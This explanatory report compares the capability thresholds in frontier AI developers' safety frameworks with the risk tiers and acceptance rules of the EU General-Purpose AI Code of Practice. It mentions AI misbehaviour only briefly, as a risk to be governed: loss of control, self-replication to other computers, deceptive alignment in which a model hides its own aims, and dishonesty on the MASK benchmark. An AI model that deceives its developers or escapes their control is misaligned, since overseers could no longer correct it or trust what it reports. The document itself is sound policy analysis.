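# Risk acceptance criteria in frontier AI safety frameworks: developers' capability thresholds and the EU Code of Practice

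## Acceptable risk, developer safety frameworks and the EU Code

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule an organisation fixes in advance for deciding whether a risk is low enough to go ahead. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used such criteria for decades. Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most advanced models. Most of these frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer says it must add safeguards. In July 2025 the European Commission published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" from here on) commit to writing down acceptance criteria and following them when they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

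A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while an acceptance criterion is used to decide whether the risk remaining after safeguards is small enough. A developer could in principle publish many capability thresholds without ever stating how much risk is too much. To tell whether a given developer has done this, readers need some background on how older industries decide what risk to accept.

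### Risk, and the steps of managing it

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, distinguishes between hazard and risk. Its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that the harm arises. Spent fuel is a hazard wherever it is, but the risk it poses depends on the shielding, the cooling and who is nearby.

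Most safety work considers both the probability and the severity of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) use the definition of risk that combines the two, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. They give less weight to the broader definition in ISO 31000, the general management standard, which treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and so includes opportunities as well as losses.

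The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that kills ten people then equals a one-in-a-million chance of one that kills 100,000, because the expected number of deaths is 0.1 in both cases. Regulators do not always treat two such risks as equal. ONR has separate targets for accidents that could kill 100 people or more. It warns that the likelihood of rare, very severe events is harder to estimate because there is little historical experience of them, and most of the risks in AI safety frameworks are of this kind.

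Ziosi and colleagues, following ISO 31000, divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For example, suppose the operator of a chemical plant decides during planning that it will not run a process with more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of killing a neighbour. It lists the ways gas could escape, estimates how likely each one is and how far the gas would spread, and compares the resulting risk with its limit. If the risk is too high, it adds a valve or a wall and estimates again. It runs the process only once the estimate is below the limit. The operator has to set the limit first, because if it had already seen the estimate, it could always choose a limit that the process would meet.

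Safety engineers call the risk before any safeguards the inherent risk, and the risk that remains once safeguards are in place the residual risk. The operator in the example compares its residual risk with the criterion.

### Kinds of acceptance criterion

The chemical plant's criterion is a numerical limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two real examples of such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would keep an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have any one such failure about once a century. The limit goes back to a 1988 circular, *AC 25.1309-1A*, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted major failure conditions to be "improbable" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable",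 so that the permitted likelihood shrinks as the harm grows. In August 2024 the FAA replaced the circular with *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which has no legal force of its own but gives guidance on how a manufacturer can show that it meets a binding regulation.

The other limit comes from the British nuclear industry. Koessler and colleagues report that it treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million per plant-year as broadly acceptable. Between these two levels, which differ by a factor of 100, a risk estimate alone is not enough to justify a plant. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) describe the same three-part division in industrial safety generally and call the middle band the region of tolerable risk.

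In Britain, a nuclear operator must show that its risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This criterion contains no fixed figure. The operator must keep adding safeguards until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no formula for gross disproportion and judges case by case, but its starting point is evidence given to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which suggested a factor of ten for high risks. At that factor, an operator facing a high risk would have to spend £5 million on a safeguard that averts £1 million of expected harm, but could decline to spend £15 million.

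Koessler and colleagues also list best available technology, a criterion that concerns the equipment used. Under such a rule, a factory that fits the most effective filter on the market may run, however much pollution it still emits. An inspector can check compliance fairly easily, but without learning much about how large the remaining harm is.

Other rules compare a new system with existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers reason similarly when they speak of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Such an assessment depends heavily on the baseline. If every developer measures its new model against its competitors' latest ones, the total risk can climb steadily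 while no single release adds much to it. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and they find that developers use quite different baselines, from human performance to the company's own previous model.

Older industries do not quantify every risk either. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, does not apply its risk-informed framework to security decisions, because the threat comes from an "intelligent adversary" who plans, and whose behaviour does not lend itself to numerical estimates as many safety concerns do. It judges security qualitatively, considering who might attack, how attractive the target is and what the consequences would be. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because too many different things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.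 A terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack is also an intelligent adversary, so criticising AI developers for lacking an aviation-style number for misuse holds them to a standard that ONR does not apply to sabotage. Developers still need a criterion, because even a regulator that cannot use a number has to decide what is good enough.

### Capability thresholds

A numerical limit for AI might follow the template for a "risk threshold" offered by Koessler and colleagues. A developer picks an amount of economic damage, and its system may raise cybercriminals' chance of causing that much damage by no more than a fixed number of percentage points. To apply the threshold, the developer would have to know how many criminals would try, how many of them would have succeeded anyway with other tools, and how well the victims defend themselves, none of which it can learn from the model itself.

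A capability threshold lets the developer avoid those questions, or at least deal with them earlier and more loosely. The developer describes an ability it considers dangerous, such as guiding someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that ability and adds safeguards once a model has it or comes close. The testing is difficult, but a developer can do it before release and before the model has harmed anyone. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled and capability thresholds easier to evaluate reliably, and that ease is probably the main reason developers chose capability thresholds. The industry's Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It considers thresholds essential to any framework but finds those that limit risk directly hard to put into practice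 for AI.

Capability is only a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often leave out context, above all the threat landscape, meaning who might cause harm and what they want. A model that anyone can download is more dangerous than the same model offered only to vetted users, but its capabilities are the same in both cases, and so is its position relative to a capability threshold. In 2026 they still listed as an open problem how to define acceptance criteria for frontier AI that have a meaningful connection to harm.

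*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2024) credits the idea of a published framework built on such thresholds to METR itself, a research non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve developers with published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

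Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels. METR quotes its explanation that it modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, under which a laboratory uses stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens. Each biosafety level specifies precautions but not an acceptable probability of escape, so a developer that borrows the scheme does not get such a figure from it.

### What governments had asked for by 2024

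By then, developers had received several requests for something closer to an acceptance criterion. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for all kinds of organisations. Koessler and colleagues point to its use of "risk tolerances", NIST's term for how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. NIST left each organisation to set its own level.

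The British government was more specific in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of good practice it published on 27 October, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The survey covers nine areas, and the government had also asked several leading companies to set out their own policies in each. The practices under one area, "responsible capability scaling", include fixing risk thresholds in advance. A developer would describe a level of risk that it would not accept, such as a significant increase in the risk of cyberattacks. It would link this level to dangerous capabilities and to specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. It would commit to particular safeguards at each threshold and assess the residual risk with those safeguards in place.

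Acceptance criteria appear by name at that last step. The government noted that they are standard in many other contexts, said they could be quantitative or qualitative, and gave ALARP as its example. A document addressed to these companies therefore used the ordinary vocabulary of risk management only weeks after Anthropic published its framework and before OpenAI published its own. The companies did not have to adopt that vocabulary, since the government presented the practices as a snapshot of promising ideas and said they were not policy to be enforced.

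At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, voluntarily committed to publishing safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each framework would set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits the companies to explaining how they chose the thresholds and giving examples of situations they would find intolerable. A company would develop or deploy a model further only if it assessed that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguards could keep the risks below them.

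Taken alone, that is an acceptance criterion with a decision rule. The company estimates the residual risk and stops if it exceeds a threshold. But a definition at the end of the text loosens this considerably by allowing companies to define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

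These two parts of the text are hard to reconcile. Safeguards reduce residual risk but often leave the underlying capability intact. For example, a model that can help to design a pathogen may well keep that ability even when a filter stops it from answering. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for residual risk to stay "below" a threshold defined as a capability. A company could define its thresholds in a way the text expressly permits and still have nothing to compare its residual risk with. "Intolerable" also corresponds only to the upper limit in the nuclear scheme. A nuclear operator under that limit still has to show that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce risk, and the Seoul text has no clear counterpart to that duty.

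Governments at the summit agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these would cover when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, and proposals were to be ready for discussion before the French summit. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, surveyed experts on risk thresholds. Its *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* defines them as "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". Under this definition, crossing a threshold means the developer must do more to reduce risk, but how much risk may remain afterwards is a separate question.

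### The AI Act and the Code

The European Union made part of this a legal duty. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers of general-purpose models have had obligations since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from such models. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Code of Practice supplies it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that providers may show they comply with the Act by other means. According to the same overview, the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, with a further year for models that were on the market before August 2025. Besides chapters on transparency and copyright, the Code has a Safety and Security chapter for models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter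 commits to define measurable risk tiers, to judge with a safety margin whether its risks are acceptable, and to proceed only if they are.

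## What the EU Code asks a developer to write down

A company that signs the Code has to write two documents about acceptable risk. Its safety framework sets the criteria for all its models. The company also completes a Model Report before putting a particular model on the EU market, to explain why that model's risks are acceptable. The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides a signatory's duties into ten commitments, each with numbered measures. Commitment 4 contains the rules on acceptance, which a developer applies after identifying its risks under Commitment 2 and analysing them under Commitment 3.

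A developer must settle its framework no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk or two weeks before the model goes on the market, whichever comes first. It must then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days. A developer will usually have most of its test results two weeks before launch, so a company writing its first framework can still fit its criteria to those results, unlike the operator of the chemical plant. A company that already has a framework has less room to do this, since it must explain every change in a changelog and reassess the framework at least every twelve months.

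### Identifying and estimating the risks

Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists four "specified" systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as help with building a weapon
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission named the same four risks when enforcement began in August 2026 and added threats to fundamental rights. Fundamental rights are not on the specified list, so a signatory has to work out for itself whether its model threatens them on a systemic scale. It lists the risks the model could pose, examines the nature and sources of each, and keeps the systemic ones. For each of these, it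 writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.

The analysis starts with information from outside the model, such as incident records, market analyses and interviews with experts. The developer then tests the model and builds a risk model from the scenarios. Finally, Measure 3.4 requires signatories of the Code to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. Companies that made the Seoul commitments could define their thresholds by capability without producing such an estimate.

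However, the estimate may be quite rough. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of a suitable format. The first is a one-word score, such as "moderate" or "critical". The second pairs a verbal probability with a verbal impact, such as "unlikely" with "high". Only the third uses numbers, pairing a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Measure 3.4 does not require a developer to say what probability it means by "unlikely", so one company could use the word for a one-in-ten chance and another for one in ten thousand.

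There are decent reasons for this latitude. Several of the specified risks involve an intelligent adversary, as sabotage does, and Britain's nuclear regulator also judges sabotage qualitatively. The measure also requires estimation methods that are at least state of the art, which should make a one-word score harder to defend if quantitative methods improve.

### Tiers and the argument for them

The central provision is Measure 4.1, which requires the developer to define "appropriate systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer may add other elements to the definition, including risk estimates and the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do.

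Suppose a developer writes three tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the first when it noticeably speeds up a competent hacker. It reaches the second when, working alone, it breaks into a small, poorly defended test network in at least half its attempts, and the third when it does the same to a network defended like a bank's. If the newest model is at the second tier, the scale satisfies the Code because the third has not been reached. Once a model reaches the third, the developer has to add a fourth so that it still has a higher tier to watch for.

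The developer must also outline in its framework which safeguards it would need at each tier. Up to this point, the scheme closely resembles the capability thresholds developers were already using.

The next two parts of Measure 4.1 require the developer to describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to justify how this use "ensures that each identified systemic risk" and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. In the cyber example, the developer might write that a model at the second tier is acceptable if it runs only on the company's own servers, behind a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. To justify this, it would need evidence that the filter works and an argument that the attacks still getting through would do tolerable damage.

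This account of use also eases the difficulty in the Seoul text, which might leave a company with only a capability threshold to compare its residual risk with. If the framework has a rule for which safeguards make a given tier acceptable, adding a safeguard can change the verdict even though the model stays at the same tier. Whether such a rule is a real acceptance criterion depends on how well the developer connects it to harm.

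The requirement to judge overall risk is easy to overlook and may be the hardest to meet. Suppose a developer thinks each of the four specified risks has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and accepts each one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 3.9%, and the developer must decide whether that is acceptable too. A company that uses only capability tiers cannot do this calculation, because hacking skill and biological knowledge have no common unit, so it would have to argue in words that the overall risk is acceptable.

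The Code requires tiers for the four specified risks. For any other systemic risk, the developer may define different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They may be unsuitable for threats to fundamental rights, since a model used to screen job applicants could discriminate on a large scale without any unusual capability.

The estimate and the criterion are less closely connected in the Code than in the chemical plant. A signatory must produce an estimate under Measure 3.4 and define tiers under Measure 4.1, but it doesn't have to include the estimate in the tiers. It only has to take the estimate "into account", along with everything else it has learned, when it determines whether the risk is acceptable.

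### The margin, the forecast and the decision

When the developer applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that accounts for three possibilities listed in Measure 4.1. The source of the risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to bring out everything the model could do. The safeguards may fail because someone circumvents them or switches them off. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code sets no minimum size. In the cyber example, the developer might treat its model as having reached the third tier once it succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, rather than waiting until it succeeds in half.

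Measure 1.1 also requires the developer to estimate in its framework, for each systemic risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The developer may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. A company that expects to reach its next cyber tier in nine months then knows roughly how long it has to build the safeguards for that tier.

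Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, placing it on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the developer can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, then before proceeding it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment, starting with identifying the risks. The timeline estimates therefore bear on this decision, since a developer that has forecast an unacceptable risk for the coming months can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

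The rule covers development as well as release, but its timing is unclear. Measure 1.2 requires the full cycle of assessment at least before a model goes on the market. Before then, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of computing power, and expands the assessment if the results warrant it. Read literally, Measure 4.2 would require the developer to determine that the risks are acceptable before it continues training at all, whereas under Measure 1.2 it could train a model for months relying on the lighter tests. The difference matters for risks that arise before release, most obviously loss of control.

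Once the developer has decided to proceed, Measure 7.2 requires it to justify in the Model Report why the risks are acceptable. The justification must be detailed, include the safety margins, and describe the conditions under which it "would no longer hold". The developer also explains how it made the decision and whether governments, outside evaluators or others influenced it. Elsewhere in the report, it compares the risks with safeguards in place to those of the model "fully elicited", meaning after testers have done their best to bring out its abilities. This gives the AI Office something close to the safety engineer's comparison of residual and inherent risk.

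Under Commitment 10 of the Code, companies publish only summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "as necessary" (text reproduced on an unofficial website, Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). An outsider who finds no argument for acceptability in a published summary therefore cannot be sure that the full document lacks one.

### What the developer chooses for itself

None of these measures sets a maximum probability of harm, and Measure 4.1 doesn't define "acceptable", so the developer chooses the level of risk and then argues for its choice. A company could accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a major cyberattack, or use a criterion with no number. By contrast, the authority sets the figure in the aviation and nuclear limits described earlier.

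The choice does have some constraints. The framework as a whole must be state of the art, and a regulator could perhaps object to criteria much vaguer than those of other leading companies. The Code's opening recitals also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data. But a developer that gives precaution little weight can still satisfy a requirement to be "appropriate", unless the AI Office disagrees.

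It is especially tempting for a developer to set the level by comparison with other companies' models. The Code itself uses such a comparison when it exempts models from the security commitment if they are less capable than one anyone can already download. Stealing an exempt model would give a thief little that isn't already free. Some safety frameworks have a broader "marginal-risk" clause, which can allow a company to release a riskier model if competitors have released comparably unsafe ones.

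The AI Office discussed these clauses with companies on 17 July 2026 in the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, as CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* also records. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office accepts them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. A company would have to document which competing model it used as its reference and which checks it still carried out. The magazine adds that the Office had no final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe. If this account is right, the Office still lets a company decide how much risk it accepts, but the company cannot justify its decision simply by pointing to what its rivals accept.

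### How the text changed in drafting

The experts published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants had little time to respond. The chairs of the working groups (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues) took written comments on the first draft only until 28 November 2024.

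The Code's second draft had three layers: commitments, measures, and key performance indicators for judging whether a company has carried out a measure. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) wrote in the introduction to *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had mainly refined these layers and spent less effort on making the parts fit together. The final text has commitments and measures but no indicators, which leaves more to the judgement of the company and the AI Office, including what makes a tier measurable.

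The most important change for acceptance criteria was the removal of the "unacceptable" tier included in *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), which was open for comments until 30 March 2025. The final Measure 4.1 instead requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company can meet this requirement with a top tier at which it only promises better safeguards, and none of its tiers has to require it to stop.

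Critics could reasonably see this as a retreat, because a tier labelled unacceptable would have forced each developer to commit to a limit, publicly or at least to the regulator. But a capability is rarely unacceptable in itself. For example, a model that could design a pathogen might pose little risk on an isolated computer in a government laboratory. Under the final text, the developer sets the limit when it explains how it uses the tiers, so the limit can take safeguards into account. This is more accurate in principle, but a developer can more easily be vague about a limit in a long argument than about one on a scale.

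METR wrote a template framework based on the Code's third draft, then revised it for the final text. The August 2025 version (METR, 2025) has separate headings for the acceptance determination and for estimated timelines to higher tiers. METR cautions that a company using the template might still fall short of the Code.

### Legal force and signatories

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the voluntary Code is an adequate way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). But the Code's own objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The law firm UGGC Avocats goes somewhat too far in *AI Act* (2025) when it writes that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance.

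The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A signatory that proceeds with a model in breach of its own criteria would therefore give the AI Office a fairly clear case. But because each company writes its own criteria, it has an incentive to keep them loose and make a breach less likely. The main protection against this is the duty to justify the criteria, and its strength depends on how willing the AI Office is to reject a poor justification.

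By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories of the full Code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Most of the smaller companies on the list probably have no model with systemic risk, so the chapter does not yet apply to them. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. These three companies still have to meet the Act's requirements for any model it covers, but they do not have to write tiers or timeline estimates in the form the Code sets out.

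Signatories may also withdraw their signatures at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version. The Office would therefore need the companies' consent to introduce a numerical limit through the Code.

### Enforcement and guidance up to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and fine providers. The Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

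The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other concerned model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the second set's recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

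Mondaq does not list acceptance criteria among the subjects of the requests. The answers could still be relevant to them, because a developer uses external evaluations and monitoring to check whether its risks remain acceptable. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate a model under Article 92 of the Act.

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a detailed interpretation of Commitment 8, under which companies assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risk. It starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and the purpose of each rule, and compares the result with practice in other safety-critical industries. The same method would favour a demanding reading of "appropriate" tiers in Measure 4.1, because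 the tiers are meant to keep risk acceptable and the older industries usually tie their criteria to harm.

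## Developers' capability thresholds compared with the Code's risk tiers

Anyone can check a developer's published capability thresholds against four conditions from the Code's rules on risk tiers. The thresholds must describe what a model can do, be measurable, include a level that the model has not reached, and cover the four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

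Of these conditions, only "measurable" needs much interpretation, since the Code doesn't define it. Under a workable standard from the British government's 2023 survey of good practice, observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached a threshold. A driving test roughly meets this standard, even though the examiner doesn't measure skill on a scale.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first frameworks before the Code existed, so a 2023 threshold that fails one of these tests did not breach it. The failures are still informative because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since signed the Code and kept some of the old thresholds almost word for word.

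### Thresholds in force before 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and placed the company's models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with having no language model, or if it showed early signs of autonomy, such as being able to copy itself to other computers and keep running there.

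Anthropic also promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had a model at the level below. The Code later set a similar rule for tiers not yet reached. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the promise in March 2025, four months before the final Code, because it had found that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, Anthropic committed at the time to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

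Until October 2024, Anthropic used "safety level" to mean both a set of safeguards and the ability that makes them necessary. It then limited "AI Safety Level" to the safeguards and called the ability a "Capability Threshold". A model reached the CBRN threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. METR quotes this wording from the May 2025 edition, and most of it is still in the policy. Another threshold covered models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. Self-replication became a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test further without automatically adding safeguards.

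OpenAI had the most regular scheme. Its Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, and described each at the same four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model reached the Critical level for CBRN if, for example, it enabled an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", meaning a new kind of weapon comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens. It reached the Critical level for persuasion if its output could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

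Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. It set "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, as summarised in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. A model would reach one of the cybersecurity levels if it was capable of "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture", meaning that it could find easy targets and break into them without human direction.

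| Framework | Defined by capabilities? | Measurable? | Tier not yet reached? | All four specified risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Mostly; part of ASL-3 is an increase in risk | Partly; named tests for autonomy | Yes, ASL-3 | No; no level for manipulation |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | Partly; verbal descriptions | Yes, Critical in all four categories | Yes, if model autonomy counts as loss of control |
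| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Yes | Partly; some levels suggest a test | Yes | No; no level for manipulation, and only biology within CBRN |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Yes | Partly; no fixed tests | Yes | No; cyber offence under investigation, nothing on manipulation |

The companies easily passed the test of having a tier that their models had not reached, but mainly because the models were still weak. Comparing which risks the frameworks cover is more informative. OpenAI's beta framework, the second-oldest, is the only one with a level for every risk that the Code would later specify. Anthropic considered persuasive models but concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" for a commitment, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the developers' 2025 frameworks with the Code.

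### Why measurability is the weak point

Anthropic's CBRN threshold shows why each framework gets only a "partly" for measurability. A company can test whether a model helps novices by running an uplift trial, in which one group uses the model and another uses only ordinary tools such as a search engine. METR reports that Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose 20% of the people with a search engine complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and 35% of those with the model do. Two biologists could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the model "significantly" helped, because the threshold doesn't specify how large a difference counts.

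Anthropic's 2023 policy was more definite on autonomy because it named tests in advance. The company found this awkward within a year. Anthropic (2026) reports replacing the policy's placeholder tasks with ones it considered better, even though the policy arguably required it to amend the text first. In October 2024 it dropped fixed tests and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be stricter than the real threshold, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

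These are good reasons, but a developer that picks its tests after building a model has more room to reach the answer it wants, and an outside observer has less to check. Anthropic reported this difficulty itself in early 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

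xAI went to the opposite extreme in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's framework allowed a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest in less than half of cases on MASK, a public benchmark. Anyone who runs these tests would get a clear answer, but the institute found that xAI had not tied either figure to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards. The biology figure also fails the Code's capability test, since it measures how often a model refuses. A model that knew exactly how to build a weapon would meet xAI's limit as long as it nearly always declined to explain.

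The most measurable thresholds at the three larger developers concern the speed of AI research, for which they have their own records, while no company has a comparable record of how quickly people build biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute names one such threshold at Anthropic and one at OpenAI as exceptions to thresholds that are otherwise mostly qualitative. OpenAI places a model at the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months.

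### The 2025 revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. It dropped the Low and Medium levels, at which OpenAI had required no special safeguards for release. It reserved High for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical for those that create "a qualitatively new threat vector". According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework puts severe harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

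The new version had three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address outside the framework through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI made long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological threats research categories, which it studies without setting High and Critical levels.

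OpenAI therefore went from covering all four risks to covering two well and loss of control only in part, three months before the final Code made all four compulsory. The definition of severe harm probably made persuasion hard to keep, because nobody can easily trace a particular number of deaths to a chatbot that shifts millions of opinions slightly over several years. But arguing for a different method of control doesn't show that the risk is small, and the Code requires tiers for manipulation whatever method a company prefers.

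The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, of 4 February 2025, added capability levels for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing its own (summarised in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). The third, of 22 September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation, which the company labelled exploratory. The framework then had at least a provisional threshold for each of the Code's four specified risks.

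The third version of Google DeepMind's framework also uses a different kind of threshold from the first. The company explained that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that most need strict governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model now reaches the CBRN level if it helps actors with low to medium resources in certain reference scenarios, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The 2026 edition defines its cyber level in almost the same terms.

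Under the cyber level of May 2024, a tester can check whether a model can automate attacks on poorly defended organisations by building a few poorly defended networks and having the model attack them. Under the newer level, the tester has to find out whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale", which also requires knowing who would use the model, how often they would try, and how much damage a successful attack would do. The newer level is closer to what a regulator cares about, but two competent teams are less likely to agree on whether a model has reached it.

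The Code permits the newer kind of threshold, since a developer may add risk estimates to a tier as long as the tier is defined by capabilities and is measurable. Google DeepMind could meet both conditions by publishing its reference scenarios and the estimates that link test results to harm, or by giving them to the AI Office.

### Anthropic's policy after the 2026 rewrite

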